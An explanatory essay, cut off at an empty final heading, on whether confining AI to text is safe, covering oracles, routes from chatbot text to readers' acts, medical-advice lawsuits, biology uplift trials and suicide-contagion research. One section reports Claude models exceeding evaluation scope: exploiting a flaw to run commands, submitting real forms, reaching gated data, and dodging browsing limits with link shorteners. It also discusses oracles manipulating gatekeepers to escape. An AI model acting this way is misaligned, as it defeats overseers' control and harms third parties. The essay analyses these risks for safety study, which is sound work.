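# Human readers as actuators for AI systems confined to text output

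## What it means to confine an AI to text

An AI system affects the physical world through actuators, the parts that carry out its output, such as the motor in a factory robot or the network connection in a program that sends email or buys shares. One obvious precaution against a system that might go wrong is to confine it, which means removing its actuators so that its only output is text on a screen.

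An AI confined to text can still affect the world through readers who act on what it writes. A person who follows its instructions carries out the system's output much as a motor would, so in a broad sense the reader is also an actuator. Whether confinement makes a system safe therefore depends on what readers do at least as much as on the system itself.

The best-known form of confinement is the oracle, an AI system that only answers questions. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined the idea in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012). *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) lists the conditions this oracle meets: it is on a single physical machine, its operators can reset it, it receives background information through a read-only channel, and it is at least as intelligent as a human. Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke later proposed two tighter designs.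 The counterfactual oracle is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer, and the low-bandwidth oracle must pick its answer from a short list fixed in advance.

Kenton and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind used a broader definition. Their "language agents" include any system that acts only through text, whether in free conversation or in answer to questions, and at any level of ability. This includes ordinary language models, which developers train on huge amounts of web text to predict the next word.

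The difference between answering and acting is small. In the discussion below an online essay signed "Steve", *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research*, someone asked about a phone assistant that could call the hospital on request. Steve classed it as an agent, meaning a system that takes actions of its own. An assistant that shows the hospital's number and leaves the user to dial it has only answered a question, even though the ambulance comes in both cases.

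### Safe, or only safer

People who favour confinement may be claiming either that a text-only system is safe, meaning that it can do no harm or too little to matter, or that it is safer than the same system with direct access to motors or networks. The second claim is much easier to defend, because the unconfined system can also print text, so it can do everything the confined one can and more.

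Even if a text-only system is safer than an agent per use, it can do more harm in total if people use it more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent does serious harm in one use out of 100,000 and a text-only system in one out of a million. If people trust the text-only system enough to use it a hundred times as often, it does ten times as much harm in total.

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that oracles may be safer but remain dangerous. They recommended sensible physical controls and wanted more research on how to understand and control an oracle's motivations.

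Kenton and colleagues suggest that researchers had neglected systems confined to text, perhaps because they thought such systems could do little damage. They cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) for this perception, but the original is more careful than the citation implies. In a passage on trends that make accidents a more pressing problem, including growing autonomy, Amodei and colleagues wrote that systems that only recommend something to a human user "typically have relatively limited potential to cause harm", whereas a machine in control of an industrial process can do harm that people may be unable to correct or oversee. Kenton and colleagues drop the "typically" in their paraphrase. More importantly, the remark is one sentence comparing two kinds of system in a paper about other things. It amounts to a claim that text-only systems are safer and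 a guess about how much safer, and Amodei and colleagues offered no evidence for the guess.

When an AI system can only make recommendations, a person decides whether to act on them. This safeguard is probably the greatest benefit of confining an AI to text, and it works as long as the reader can judge the advice. It fails when the text has misled the reader.

Kenton and colleagues challenge the perception that language agents are harmless, but they too call them "arguably safer" than agents that act directly, and give this as a reason to work first on making language agents behave well. None of these authors claims that a text-only system is safe, but they disagree about how much danger remains when a system has no other actuators.

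### The case for oracles

Steve's essay gives a defender's case, though Steve offered it with "low confidence" and added a note in 2022 saying that it has some errors and no longer reflects the author's thinking. It argues against a claim about competition taken from a 2016 essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern. The claim is that even if somebody built a safe oracle, companies would gain more by letting their systems act, so a general agreement never to build powerful agents would be very hard to keep.

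Steve thinks this gets things backwards. However safe a design is, people will always be tempted by one that is more powerful and less safe, so at some point society has to agree to stop. The oracle stage is a good place to stop because the rule is simple. Oracles may do nothing "except output pixels onto a screen", and an outside auditor has at least a chance of checking that. A rule for agents would have to define how small their effects must be, and that line would be blurred from the start. Steve also expects a technical barrier. If an agent asks permission before it acts, a rogue employee could switch off that step. Turning an oracle into a free-roaming agent should take more work, though according to the essay nobody knows how much more. People who stop at oracles may also give up less than it seems, since they can ask an oracle how to design a better oracle or a safe agent.

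Some of this still looks right, particularly the point about auditors. But the essay says little about readers because it assumes that the oracle's answers are honest and non-manipulative, and Steve acknowledges that it does not argue for this assumption. One commenter objected that the pixel rule is less clear than it looks, because the nerve cells that fire as somebody reads the screen are also an effect of the output. That is true, but an auditor can still check that the machine has no other outlet.

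Another commenter's objection seems more serious. Humans who are technically in the loop may make little difference in practice, and organisations often gain by removing them, as in high-frequency trading, where waiting for a person causes delays. If an organisation's staff approve whatever the system recommends, they technically follow the pixel rule while the system in effect runs the organisation.

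It might seem that one could at least measure how confined a system is by how little it can output. Amodei and colleagues considered a measure of this sort, called empowerment, and explained why it misleads. Empowerment is the largest possible mutual information between an agent's actions *A* and the later state of its surroundings *S*:

E = max I(A; S), taken over all the ways in which the agent might choose its actions.

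Mutual information measures, in bits, how much one can learn about *A* by observing *S*, and it can never exceed the information in *A* itself. An agent that can only press or not press a button has two possible actions, so its empowerment is at most log₂ 2 = 1 bit, even if the button cuts the power to a million homes. If someone writes down everything an agent does, its empowerment reaches the maximum because the notes preserve every action, yet the notes may change nothing that matters. Readers can resemble either case, since they may settle a grave decision on a single "yes" or leave a thousand pages unread.

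### From text to a physical act

The argument against the safety of text-only systems is short enough to set out in full:

1. Text changes what some of its readers believe.
2. Changed beliefs change what some of those readers do.
3. What people do is physical.
4. So a system that outputs only text has physical effects, through its readers.

"Believe" must be read broadly here, to include what a reader knows how to do and what the reader considers normal or possible. On that reading, the argument is valid. Acts are plainly physical, and there is little doubt that text sometimes changes a belief and that a changed belief sometimes changes an act, since recipes, timetables and advertisements depend on both.

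"Sometimes" is enough to refute only the most extreme view, that a confined system has no physical effects. The same steps apply to a public library, yet few people conclude that libraries are unsafe. A defender of confinement can accept all four lines and reply that the effects are rare and mostly harmless. A critic can answer that a chatbot, unlike a library book, writes for one particular reader and replies to what that reader says. The critic can add, as Kenton and colleagues note, that people may trust a chatbot too much because it uses natural language and is easy to mistake for a human.

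Finding out how often text changes readers' beliefs, how often those changes lead to acts, how large the effects are, and which readers are affected takes evidence as well as argument. A person may change an opinion and never act on it. If a text persuades one reader in ten, and one in a hundred of those acts, then one reader in a thousand acts. At that rate, a memo with five readers is very unlikely to lead to any act, but a service with millions of readers would lead to thousands. Averages can also hide a strong effect on a small group if the text leaves nearly everyone else unmoved.

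Studies of such effects usually report a baseline rate, which is how often an act happens in a group without the text, and a rate ratio, which is the rate after exposure to the text divided by the rate before or without it. For example, if 400 people in a town of 100,000 give blood in an ordinary month, the baseline rate is 4 per 1,000. If the local paper then prints a story about donors and 452 people give blood the next month, the rate is 4.52 per 1,000. The rate ratio is 4.52 ÷ 4 = 1.13, a 13% increase.

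If the story caused the whole increase, it brought in 52 extra donors, but nobody could distinguish them from the other 400 using the clinic's records. Something else might have caused the increase, such as a visit from a mobile clinic, and the ratio alone is not enough to rule that out. A ratio also means little without its baseline. For an act that only four people in the town do in an ordinary month, a ratio of 1.13 would mean about one extra act every two months.

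### Harm without intention

Discussions of confinement often focus on the gatekeeper, the reader who could give the system more access. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom warned that a sufficiently intelligent oracle might manipulate its gatekeepers into granting it physical actuators. In informal role-plays known as AI-box experiments, one person plays a confined AI and another plays its gatekeeper. The two communicate only by typing, and in some games the gatekeeper has agreed to let the AI out.

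Such an escape requires a capable system with something like a plan, but an ordinary reader can come to harm, or do harm, without either. Kenton and colleagues trace the problems they study to misspecification, a gap between what a designer wanted and what they built or rewarded. Learning to predict the next word of web text doesn't teach a model whether a given reader should see that word. They add that nobody yet knows how to define intent mathematically for an AI system, so nobody can verify a safety case that relies on the system having good intentions.

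They exclude several other sources of harm, including users who misunderstand an answer and people who use a system maliciously. These still matter to whether confinement is safe, because the resulting act is just as physical whoever is at fault.

Honest text can also influence what readers do. An accurate news report can lead to imitation effects, in which an act becomes more common after people read or hear about someone else doing it, even if the writer didn't intend this. An oracle that fully met Steve's assumption, and never deceived or manipulated anybody, could still print such a report.

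### Why the question is current

Confinement to text remains relevant even though most leading models now work as agents that browse websites, run code and fill in forms, because developers still fall back on cutting access when they cannot be sure of controlling an agent. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes how Claude models ran commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around a browsing tool's limits. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) reports that the company nevertheless cut internet access for its evaluations until it could guarantee control of its agents.

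The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, no longer provides internet access as standard in its cybersecurity tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In nine of 43 earlier test runs there, the model Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. Removing internet access can fail if a misconfiguration leaves a supposedly isolated model online, as happened in the tests examined in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

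If the model is really disconnected, it can no longer do the things that prompted the restriction, all of which needed a live connection. It cannot submit a form, for example, but it can still write the contents for a person to paste in. In a company's internal tests, that person would be one of a few employees who know they are testing a model. A public chatbot under the same restriction has readers of every age and state of mind, and most of them are not testing it.

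## Listing the ways a text can lead a reader to act

The readers of a public chatbot act on its text for different reasons. One may copy what a person in a story did, while another stops taking a drug because the chatbot recommended stopping. Each way a text leads to an act is a route, and it makes sense to list the routes before measuring any of them, because we often can't learn much about one from evidence about another. A study of how chatbots change political opinions cannot show whether patients take a chatbot's medical advice. Filters, which are programs or people that read a system's output and block, change or flag some of it, have the same limitation. A filter that looks for dangerous instructions would let through a news report that leads readers to copy what it describes.

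There are at least eight routes:

| Route | What the reader brings | What the text adds | Whose aim is the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Some readiness for the act, or a likeness to the person in the story | An example to copy | Usually nobody's |
| Know-how | An intention to do harm | Instructions, or help when something goes wrong | The reader's |
| Advice followed on trust | A problem, and confidence in the source | A recommendation that turns out to be bad | Usually nobody's |
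| Persuasion | An opinion or plan that could change | Arguments, flattery or pressure | The system's, or nobody's if the system is merely wrong |
| Belief or attachment built up over long conversation | Time, and often loneliness or distress | Agreement and attention, day after day | Usually nobody's |
| Request or payment for a task | Willingness to help, or a need for money | A job to do | The system's, and the worker may know nothing of it |
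| Forecast that readers make true | A stake in what other people will do | An expectation that many readers share | Usually nobody's |
| Relay | An audience of their own | Something to pass on | Anybody's or nobody's |

An aim counts as the system's here whether it came from training or from the instructions of whoever runs the system. The last column matters because many safeguards target somebody's aim. A company can try to spot users who mean harm and train a system not to manipulate people, but neither measure helps much when nobody intends the harm, as is usually the case in half of the rows.

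The same text can work by more than one route. An explanation of how to switch off a car alarm is advice when the car's owner reads it and know-how when a thief does. If the explanation is wrong, the owner may damage the car, but the thief probably fails to steal anything. The two routes are therefore worth separating, even though a filter that receives only the text cannot distinguish them. Because the routes overlap, adding up the harm from all eight would count some cases twice.

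The list may also be incomplete. A text could upset a driver so much that they crash, even if they don't copy, believe or obey anything in it, and that case doesn't fit well anywhere in the table.

### Advice followed on trust

In 2026 two sets of plaintiffs sued OpenAI over medical advice from ChatGPT. Their allegations remain untested in court.

The parents of a 31-year-old woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI in October, according to EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026). She had job interviews to prepare for and worried that her medication was affecting her speech. Her parents allege that ChatGPT gave her a plan for coming off the drug, advised her not to tell her doctor, and praised her for declining a blood test that would have measured the drug's level. She died in February. The medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death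 in epilepsy, and her parents allege that coming off the drug contributed. An OpenAI spokesman called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and told The New York Times that she had used an older version of ChatGPT that was no longer available.

The other plaintiff, a former pastor in Florida, sued in July. He alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment for symptoms that preceded a life-threatening pulmonary embolism, a blockage in an artery of the lungs, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports that he also alleges the advice often came with spiritual guidance. OpenAI says its chatbot is not intended to replace medical professionals. Both suits accuse the company of practising medicine without a licence, according to CBS News and Law360's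 *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

If the allegations are true, the Florida man came to harm by not acting, so a count of harmful acts would not include his case. People who are unsure about medical advice can ask someone else, and the woman in the epilepsy case had an appointment with a doctor who might have caught the error. The alleged advice to keep quiet removed that check.

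Lawsuits cannot show how common such cases are, because people who received good advice have no reason to sue. The amount of harm depends on how often the advice is wrong and how often people follow it.

Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes a study in which volunteers presented medical scenarios to chatbots in their own words. When one volunteer wrote of a "terrible headache", GPT-4o suggested it might be a migraine and recommended rest in a dark, quiet room. Following that advice might have killed the patient in the scenario. Subtle differences in how volunteers described the symptoms changed the answers dramatically, and the researchers do not know why. OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and newer models probably make fewer mistakes of this kind.

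People seem to follow most of the advice they get. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) describe a randomised trial they ran at the UK AI Security Institute with a representative British sample of 2,302 people. Of those who spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, 75% later reported that they had followed its advice. Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice* reports that the researchers asked two weeks after the conversation, and that the rate was still 60% for severe personal problems and high-stakes recommendations. The results rely on participants' own reports, and much of the advice may have been sensible.

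People could often follow advice with little harm if they rejected the bad advice. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do. In the first experiment, 123 psychology students answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions by text message with an adviser, GPT-4.5, which was instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the adviser was always right for some students, right half the time for others, and always wrong for the rest. The students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, the adviser always argued against the student's own answer, on a question the student felt unsure about.

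Students whose adviser had been wrong all four times still switched to its answer 61% of the time. Some of them would have switched anyway. Jones and colleagues estimated the chance of this as (1 − c)/2, where c is the student's initial confidence from 0 to 1, so a student who is guessing would switch half the time and one who is certain would never switch. Average initial confidence on the last question was 0.21, which gives a chance rate of about 40%. About 21 more students in every hundred therefore switched than chance would explain. Across all the groups, confidence on the last question rose from 21% to 76% after the conversation, while accuracy fell from 51% to 47%.

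Learning the correct answers did help. Across the four experiments, an assistant that was always wrong persuaded people 21% of the time when they learned the right answer after each conversation, and 48% of the time when they did not. (The 61% is higher than either figure, probably because students were especially unsure about the last question in the first experiment.) Outside a laboratory, people often learn the right answer late or never. Jones and colleagues give financial, dietary and career advice as examples where the result takes a long time to appear and may have several causes. With some medical advice, people may not discover the mistake until they have a medical emergency.

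A second experiment suggests that access to AI also makes people less willing to admit they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. Participants with access to the advice almost stopped suspending judgement, whether they asked for it or it appeared on the screen unprompted. They answered correctly about a third as often as participants without AI, and were nearly twice as confident.

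Both experiments measured answers to questions, and somebody deciding whether to go to hospital has more reason to be careful than the participants did. When Marcoccia and colleagues rewarded accuracy and penalised errors, participants sought and followed the advice less. They also suspended judgement more often, though still far less often than people without AI. Readers probably catch some bad advice when the stakes are high, but still miss a good deal of it.

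### Know-how for someone who already means harm

A text can offer know-how to a reader who already has a harmful aim, but it is an open question whether the text makes the reader more able to carry out that aim. Researchers can test ability by giving ordinary beginners a difficult practical task, so they don't need to recruit anyone dangerous.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran an eight-week trial in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups and asked them to complete a series of biology tasks without human guidance. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading AI models of the time. The companies' safety classifiers were switched off, so those filters cannot explain a poor result. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%)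 completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group, a difference that is not statistically significant.

With so few successes in either group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled results from all the tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have slightly hindered people or more than doubled their success rate. The AI group also tended to get further through the tasks, even when they didn't finish.

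Text itself may be part of the difficulty. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which makes sense if the hard part is best learned by watching someone do it. AI helped far more on tasks that need only a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised beginners' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

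One of the trial's researchers, writing for the evaluation organisation METR (2026), reports that the laboratory result surprised most experts and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk. The researcher also warns that such a trial measures the model's ability combined with the user's skill in getting help from it. For example, about 40% of participants never uploaded an image, although a picture can help a model work out what has gone wrong. Four new frontier models came out during the trial.

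The most important limitation of the 2025 result seems to be the pace of new model releases. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks with colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND. They found that the mid-2025 models often gave wrong advice, and that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered. Some of what looked like a lack of hands-on skill was actually due to the models failing on steps that required no laboratory work. Rodriguez and colleagues think future trials with newer models could find a larger effect, and the 2025 result is weak evidence about the models people use now.

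A more accurate model is therefore safer for the patient who trusts it but more useful to the person who means harm. Developers who improve accuracy will tend to increase the risk of deliberate harm unless they also restrict what the model will explain or to whom.

### Requests and payment

A request can work without misleading anyone about the facts. The reader only has to be willing to do the job.

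A confined system cannot pay anyone, but it can draft a job advertisement for its operator to post, and the operator can pay whoever answers. Its output can also include a direct request, such as one for an employee to paste the text into a web form.

The natural safeguard is the worker's refusal, which depends on the worker knowing what the job is for. Suppose somebody planning a burglary hires one worker to photograph the back of an office, for what looks like a property survey, and another to report what time the lights go out. Each task is innocent by itself, so neither worker has a reason to refuse. A filter that reads one message at a time would probably miss the plan too. To catch it, the filter would need to see all the tasks together, along with who requested them.

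Requests also differ from persuasion in which readers matter. A study of persuasion usually reports an average effect, but a job needs only one person to accept it. If each person who sees a request accepts with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n people accepts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each person had a hypothetical 2% chance of agreeing to a request, a request to one person would almost certainly fail. A request to a hundred people would have about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of getting at least one to agree. An experiment in which 98% of participants refused would therefore offer little reassurance about a request that reached many people.

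### Relay

Relay multiplies the other routes. A reader who does nothing else with a text may still pass it to someone who acts on it.

Suppose that each reader of a text passes it on to r new readers on average. For every original reader there will eventually be

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r)

readers in total, as long as r is less than 1. If r is 0.5 the text reaches two people for each original reader, if r is 0.9 it reaches ten, and if r is 0.95 it reaches twenty. If r is 1 or more, the text keeps spreading until it runs short of new people. Real sharing is much less regular than this, but the formula shows why relay is hard to predict. When r is close to 1, a small error in estimating it produces a large error in the number of readers.

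The texts that spread are also unusual. If a system writes a million answers and people share only the thousand most striking, later readers see those thousand. A test of the system's typical output would describe what the original readers saw but could be badly wrong about what later readers see. This can happen even if the system has no aim of its own, because readers do the selecting. Some may share a text only to mock it, which still exposes new people to it.

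A text can lose its protections when someone shares it. The person who copies an answer may leave out the warning at the end or the question that prompted it. A chatbot's developer may have set stricter rules for users who seem young or distressed, but the chatbot applies them based on the person in the conversation, so they don't protect a friend who receives a screenshot.

It is less clear whether people trust a text more when it comes from somebody they know. In the last experiment by Jones and colleagues, AI advisers persuaded participants 83% of the time, compared with 65% for human advisers. However, the human advisers were other participants who made their own arguments. A relayed text can combine an AI system's argument with a friend's reputation, which might be more persuasive than either alone.

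### Mistakes in using the list

People often mistakenly count only intended manipulation, so they concentrate on persuasion and requests and pay little attention to most of the table. This approach might exclude both medical lawsuits, because the plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of putting user engagement ahead of safety, which does not require ChatGPT to have had a harmful aim.

Readers also have trouble judging intent. Jones and colleagues asked students whether their adviser had made errors or had been instructed to argue for wrong answers. The second explanation was true, but students whose adviser was always wrong in the early conversations rated the two about equally likely, at 5.7 and 5.9 on a seven-point scale. If people who have just talked to a deceptive system cannot distinguish it from a mistaken one, their complaints won't be enough to identify which harms were intended. Intent still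 matters when choosing a remedy, because retraining a manipulative system won't stop readers from imitating an honest news report.

The other common mistake is to count only the first reader. This mistake is most obvious for relay, but it affects other routes too. A reader who gains harmful know-how from a text may use it against people who never saw the text. A forecast can come true because thousands of people act on it, including people who would have been fine if they had been its only reader. Advice can also affect someone other than the reader, as when a parent asks a chatbot about a child's fever. A survey of whether chatbots had ever harmed their users would miss any harm to the child.

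## Measuring imitation: news of suicides and mass shootings

Researchers have measured imitation better than any other way that text leads readers to act. Newspapers date their stories and governments count deaths, so anyone can check whether more people die in the weeks after a story than expected. The editors almost certainly did not intend any increase.

Most people who have suicidal thoughts get through them, and talking to someone can help. In the United States, anyone can call or text 988 at any hour, and in the UK and Ireland, Samaritans answer calls on 116 123.

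### Phillips and the expected number of deaths

People suspected that accounts of suicide could prompt imitation long before there was evidence for it. Reports of suicides among young men followed the publication of Goethe's novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther* in 1774. In 1897 the sociologist Émile Durkheim accepted that some people are open to suggestion, but he doubted that imitation was common enough to change a society's suicide rate. *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect?* (Domaradzki, 2021) reports that the debate rested on impressions for decades afterwards. In 1974 the American sociologist David Phillips found that suicides rose after the New York Times ran stories about suicide, and he called this the Werther effect.

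For each month, Phillips estimated how many deaths would have occurred without the stories by averaging the deaths in the same month a year earlier and a year later. Using the same month removes seasonal patterns, and averaging the years on either side cancels out a steady trend. He then compared this estimate with the actual number of deaths.

The method goes wrong if the later year is unusual. Fink, Santaella-Tenorio and Keyes (2018) give an example in *Increase in suicides the months after the death of Robin Williams*. Williams, an American actor and comedian, died by suicide in August 2014. The United States had 3,580 suicides in August 2013 and 3,912 in August 2015, so Phillips's method gives an expected number of 3,746 for August 2014. Fink and colleagues instead fitted a statistical model to the monthly figures from 1999 to July 2014, which predicted 3,586. The actual number was 4,003,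 an excess of 257 by Phillips's method (a rate ratio of 1.07) and 417 by the model (1.12). Both methods show a rise, but its size depends heavily on how the expected number is calculated.

### Pooling the studies

The most thorough summary appeared in the BMJ in 2020, when Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, in *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide*, pooled the results of studies from Asia, Europe, North America and Australia. They accepted only studies that compared deaths before and after news about real people and followed the population for no more than two months. Of the 31 studies that qualified, they judged 20 to have a moderate risk of bias and 11 a serious one. None had a low risk. The main analyses use only the 20, some of which contributed to more than one result:

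| What the studies measured | Number of studies | Rate ratio (95% confidence interval) | Median follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| All deaths by suicide, after reports of a celebrity's death by suicide | 14 | 1.13 (1.08 to 1.18) | 28 days |
| Deaths by the same method, when reports described the method | 11 | 1.30 (1.18 to 1.44) | 28 days |
| All deaths by suicide, for each extra article about suicide of any kind | 5 | 1.002 (0.997 to 1.008) | 1 day |

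A 13% rise is large for a population. For comparison, Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues cite a 6% rise in deaths by suicide after the global financial crisis, although that rise lasted longer.

The 13% is probably somewhat too high. Three of the 14 celebrity studies were about Robin Williams, and keeping only the best of the three lowers the rate ratio to 1.10. Adding the studies with a serious risk of bias also gives 1.10. Fewer studies than expected had small or null results, which suggests that some researchers found no effect and never published.

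The results also varied much more than chance would explain. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues say the effect depends on who died, how well the public knew them and how the media covered the death, so there is no single true effect. The pooled figure is therefore an average over the celebrities that researchers happened to study.

Most of the studies did not report a baseline rate, so the meta-analysis could not convert its ratios into numbers of deaths. An earlier one, covering ten studies of celebrities, estimated 2.6 extra deaths per million people in the following month. In a country of 50 million, that would be 130 people. (Domaradzki gives the figure as 2.6 per 100,000, which is ten times too high.)

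The 30% rise in deaths by the same method overlaps with the 13% rise in all deaths, so the two can't be added. If a method accounts for a third of all deaths by suicide, a 30% rise in those deaths raises the total by 10%. The news may have changed only the method for some people who would have died anyway, but that does not explain the whole rise in the United States after Williams's death. If it did, deaths by other methods would have fallen by as much as deaths by the reported method rose. Instead, deaths by the same method were 32% above the expected number, and deaths by all other methods were 3% above it.

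### Ordinary reporting

The five studies found no clear sign that more general reporting on suicide leads to more deaths. This result gets less attention than the one for celebrities, but it matters as much, because most of what the media publish about suicide concerns research, prevention, or people whom readers have never heard of. The harm therefore probably depends on what a text says about suicide. A filter that blocked every mention would mostly block text with no measured effect, including text that tells people where to get help.

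This evidence is weaker than the narrow confidence interval suggests, because the figure is for a single article and a celebrity's death can prompt hundreds. If the effects of separate articles multiply, thirty extra articles would give a rate ratio of 1.002³⁰, or about 1.06, with an interval from 0.91 to 1.27. The studies therefore cannot rule out that a month of heavy coverage substantially increases deaths, or that it reduces them.

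An average near zero can also result from effects in opposite directions that cancel out. These studies counted every article that matched broad search terms, so a detailed description of a method counted the same as an interview with somebody who had recovered. None of the studies in the meta-analysis graded articles by how closely they followed guidelines on reporting suicide. Most of the five also came from the same part of the world and covered only the next day or week.

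### One death in several countries

From August to December 2014, 18,690 people died by suicide in the United States, 1,841 more than the 16,849 predicted by Fink and colleagues' model. The rate ratio was 1.11. (Fink and colleagues give the increase as 9.85%, but they divided by observed deaths instead of expected deaths.) The same method had accurately predicted the figures for late 2013, before Williams died. The excess was largest in September and had fallen by almost two thirds by December, as one would expect if it depended on news coverage.

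Monthly deaths stayed near the top of the predicted range throughout 2015, long after most of the coverage had ended. Imitation of a single death should have faded by then, so something else may have been raising the rate. That factor may also explain some of the excess in 2014.

Researchers also found rises of about 10% in Canada and Australia, but not in England and Wales. There, Pitman, Fink and Whitley (2021), in *Patterns of suicide mortality in England and Wales*, counted 2,051 deaths over the same five months, compared with an expected 1,949. The difference, a rate ratio of 1.05, was not statistically significant. Their paper came out too late to be included in the BMJ meta-analysis.

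Pitman and colleagues suggest several explanations, none of which they could test. Williams may have been less popular in Britain, where *Mrs Doubtfire* earned $0.55 per head, compared with $0.84 in the United States and Canada. British reporting may have been more restrained, although other journalists criticised it strongly at the time. Middle-aged men in crisis may have had better access to help. Coroners may have recorded some suicides in other categories.

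A simpler possibility is that the effect was modest and the numbers were too small to show it clearly. The model's range for October, for example, ran from 355 to 435 deaths, about 10% either side of the middle, so a rise like the American one would barely have stood out in a single month. The result for England and Wales is compatible with no effect and with an effect about half the size of the American one.

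The most detailed evidence on timing comes from South Korea, which has had the highest suicide rate in the OECD group of richer countries. *The Werther effect of celebrity suicides* (Ha and Yang, 2021) used daily records from 2005 to 2018 to measure how the number of suicides changed after the suicides of 13 celebrities. On the day after the news, suicides were 16.4% higher than expected. That increase alone is not statistically significant by the usual standard, but the increase reached 28.8% on the fourth day and averaged 19.3% over ten days. The country averaged 37 suicides a day, so about seven more people died each day during that period.

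Ha and Yang also looked at ten celebrities who had died of illness or in accidents, and found no rise in deaths by suicide afterwards (the rate ratio was 0.97), so grief for a famous person is unlikely to explain the effect. They repeated the main analysis with false dates, 30, 60 and 90 days after the real ones, and found no significant change.

### What makes the effect larger

More coverage generally means a larger effect. When Ha and Yang split their 13 cases by number of online articles, the seven with more than 1,200 were followed by larger and longer rises in suicides. But Fu and Chan (2013), in *A Study of the Impact of Thirteen Celebrity Suicides*, found no significant rise after the South Korean death with the most news stories in its first week. They suggest that the public had unfavourable associations with the case, so fewer people identified with the person who died.

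Identification may also explain why fame matters. In the BMJ meta-analysis, the rate ratio was 1.17 in studies of entertainers and 1.08 in studies of other celebrities, including some regional politicians whom much of the public would not have known. Domaradzki cites a review by the sociologist Steven Stack in which stories about entertainers or politicians were 14.3 times more likely to produce a Werther effect than other stories. That figure describes how often researchers detected an effect, not how many people died.

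Stack also found that studies of television stories were 82% less likely to detect imitation than studies of newspaper stories. So there is no reason to think written text is too dull a medium to prompt imitation.

People respond more strongly when they resemble the person in the story, at least in South Korea. In the ten days after a celebrity's suicide, suicides rose by 34% among people aged 10 to 29 and did not rise noticeably among those over 70. The increase was 33% among women and 12.5% among men, and both groups responded more to a celebrity of their own gender. The American figures fit this pattern less well, since Williams was 63 but the largest increase was among people aged 30 to 44.

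Authors can control how much detail they give about the method more easily than any other factor. A person already thinking about suicide may learn something from that detail, in which case the story provides know-how as well as an example. This is why reporting guidelines advise against including it.

### Stories that protect

Text can also reduce the risk of suicide. The Papageno effect is a fall in suicidal thoughts or deaths after people read or hear about someone who came through a crisis. It is named after a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* who overcomes his despair after three boys talk to him. The first study of the effect, in 2010, found fewer deaths by suicide after such news reports.

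Researchers cannot ethically assign people to read stories that might harm them, but they can run randomised trials of stories they expect to help. *Effects of media stories featuring coping with suicidal crises on psychiatric patients* (Niederkrotenthaler, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2021) reports one such trial, in which 172 patients in Vienna each read a two-page newspaper article. Of these, 92 read an interview with a person who had called a crisis line and recovered, and the other 80 read about a campaign to rebuild a railway.

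Among the 99 patients with mood disorders such as depression, those who read the interview had slightly fewer suicidal thoughts a week later (0.15 standard deviations) than those who read about the railway. Among the 73 patients with other diagnoses, suicidal thoughts rose by a similar amount (0.19 standard deviations) immediately after reading. The interview also briefly lowered patients' mood and made them more willing to call a crisis line. The groups were small, and the result for other diagnoses was close to the threshold of statistical significance, but it suggests that a story written to protect people may not suit all of them.

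In *Effects of suicide prevention videos developed by and targeting adolescents*, Braun, Till and colleagues (2021) tested a five-minute video on 299 people aged 14 to 19. In the video, a 17-year-old boy describes how he got help from a teacher, friends and professionals. Compared with a video about healthy living, it reduced suicidal thoughts by 0.09 points on a six-point scale. Four weeks later the estimated difference was still 0.09 points, but the uncertainty had grown enough to include zero, and Braun and colleagues report that the effect had gone. Those who had watched the boy's story remained somewhat more willing to seek professional help.

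Both trials measured thoughts and intentions. A trial would need far more people to detect any change in deaths. The evidence that these stories save lives therefore comes from observational studies, which have the same weaknesses as studies of the Werther effect.

### Objections to the evidence

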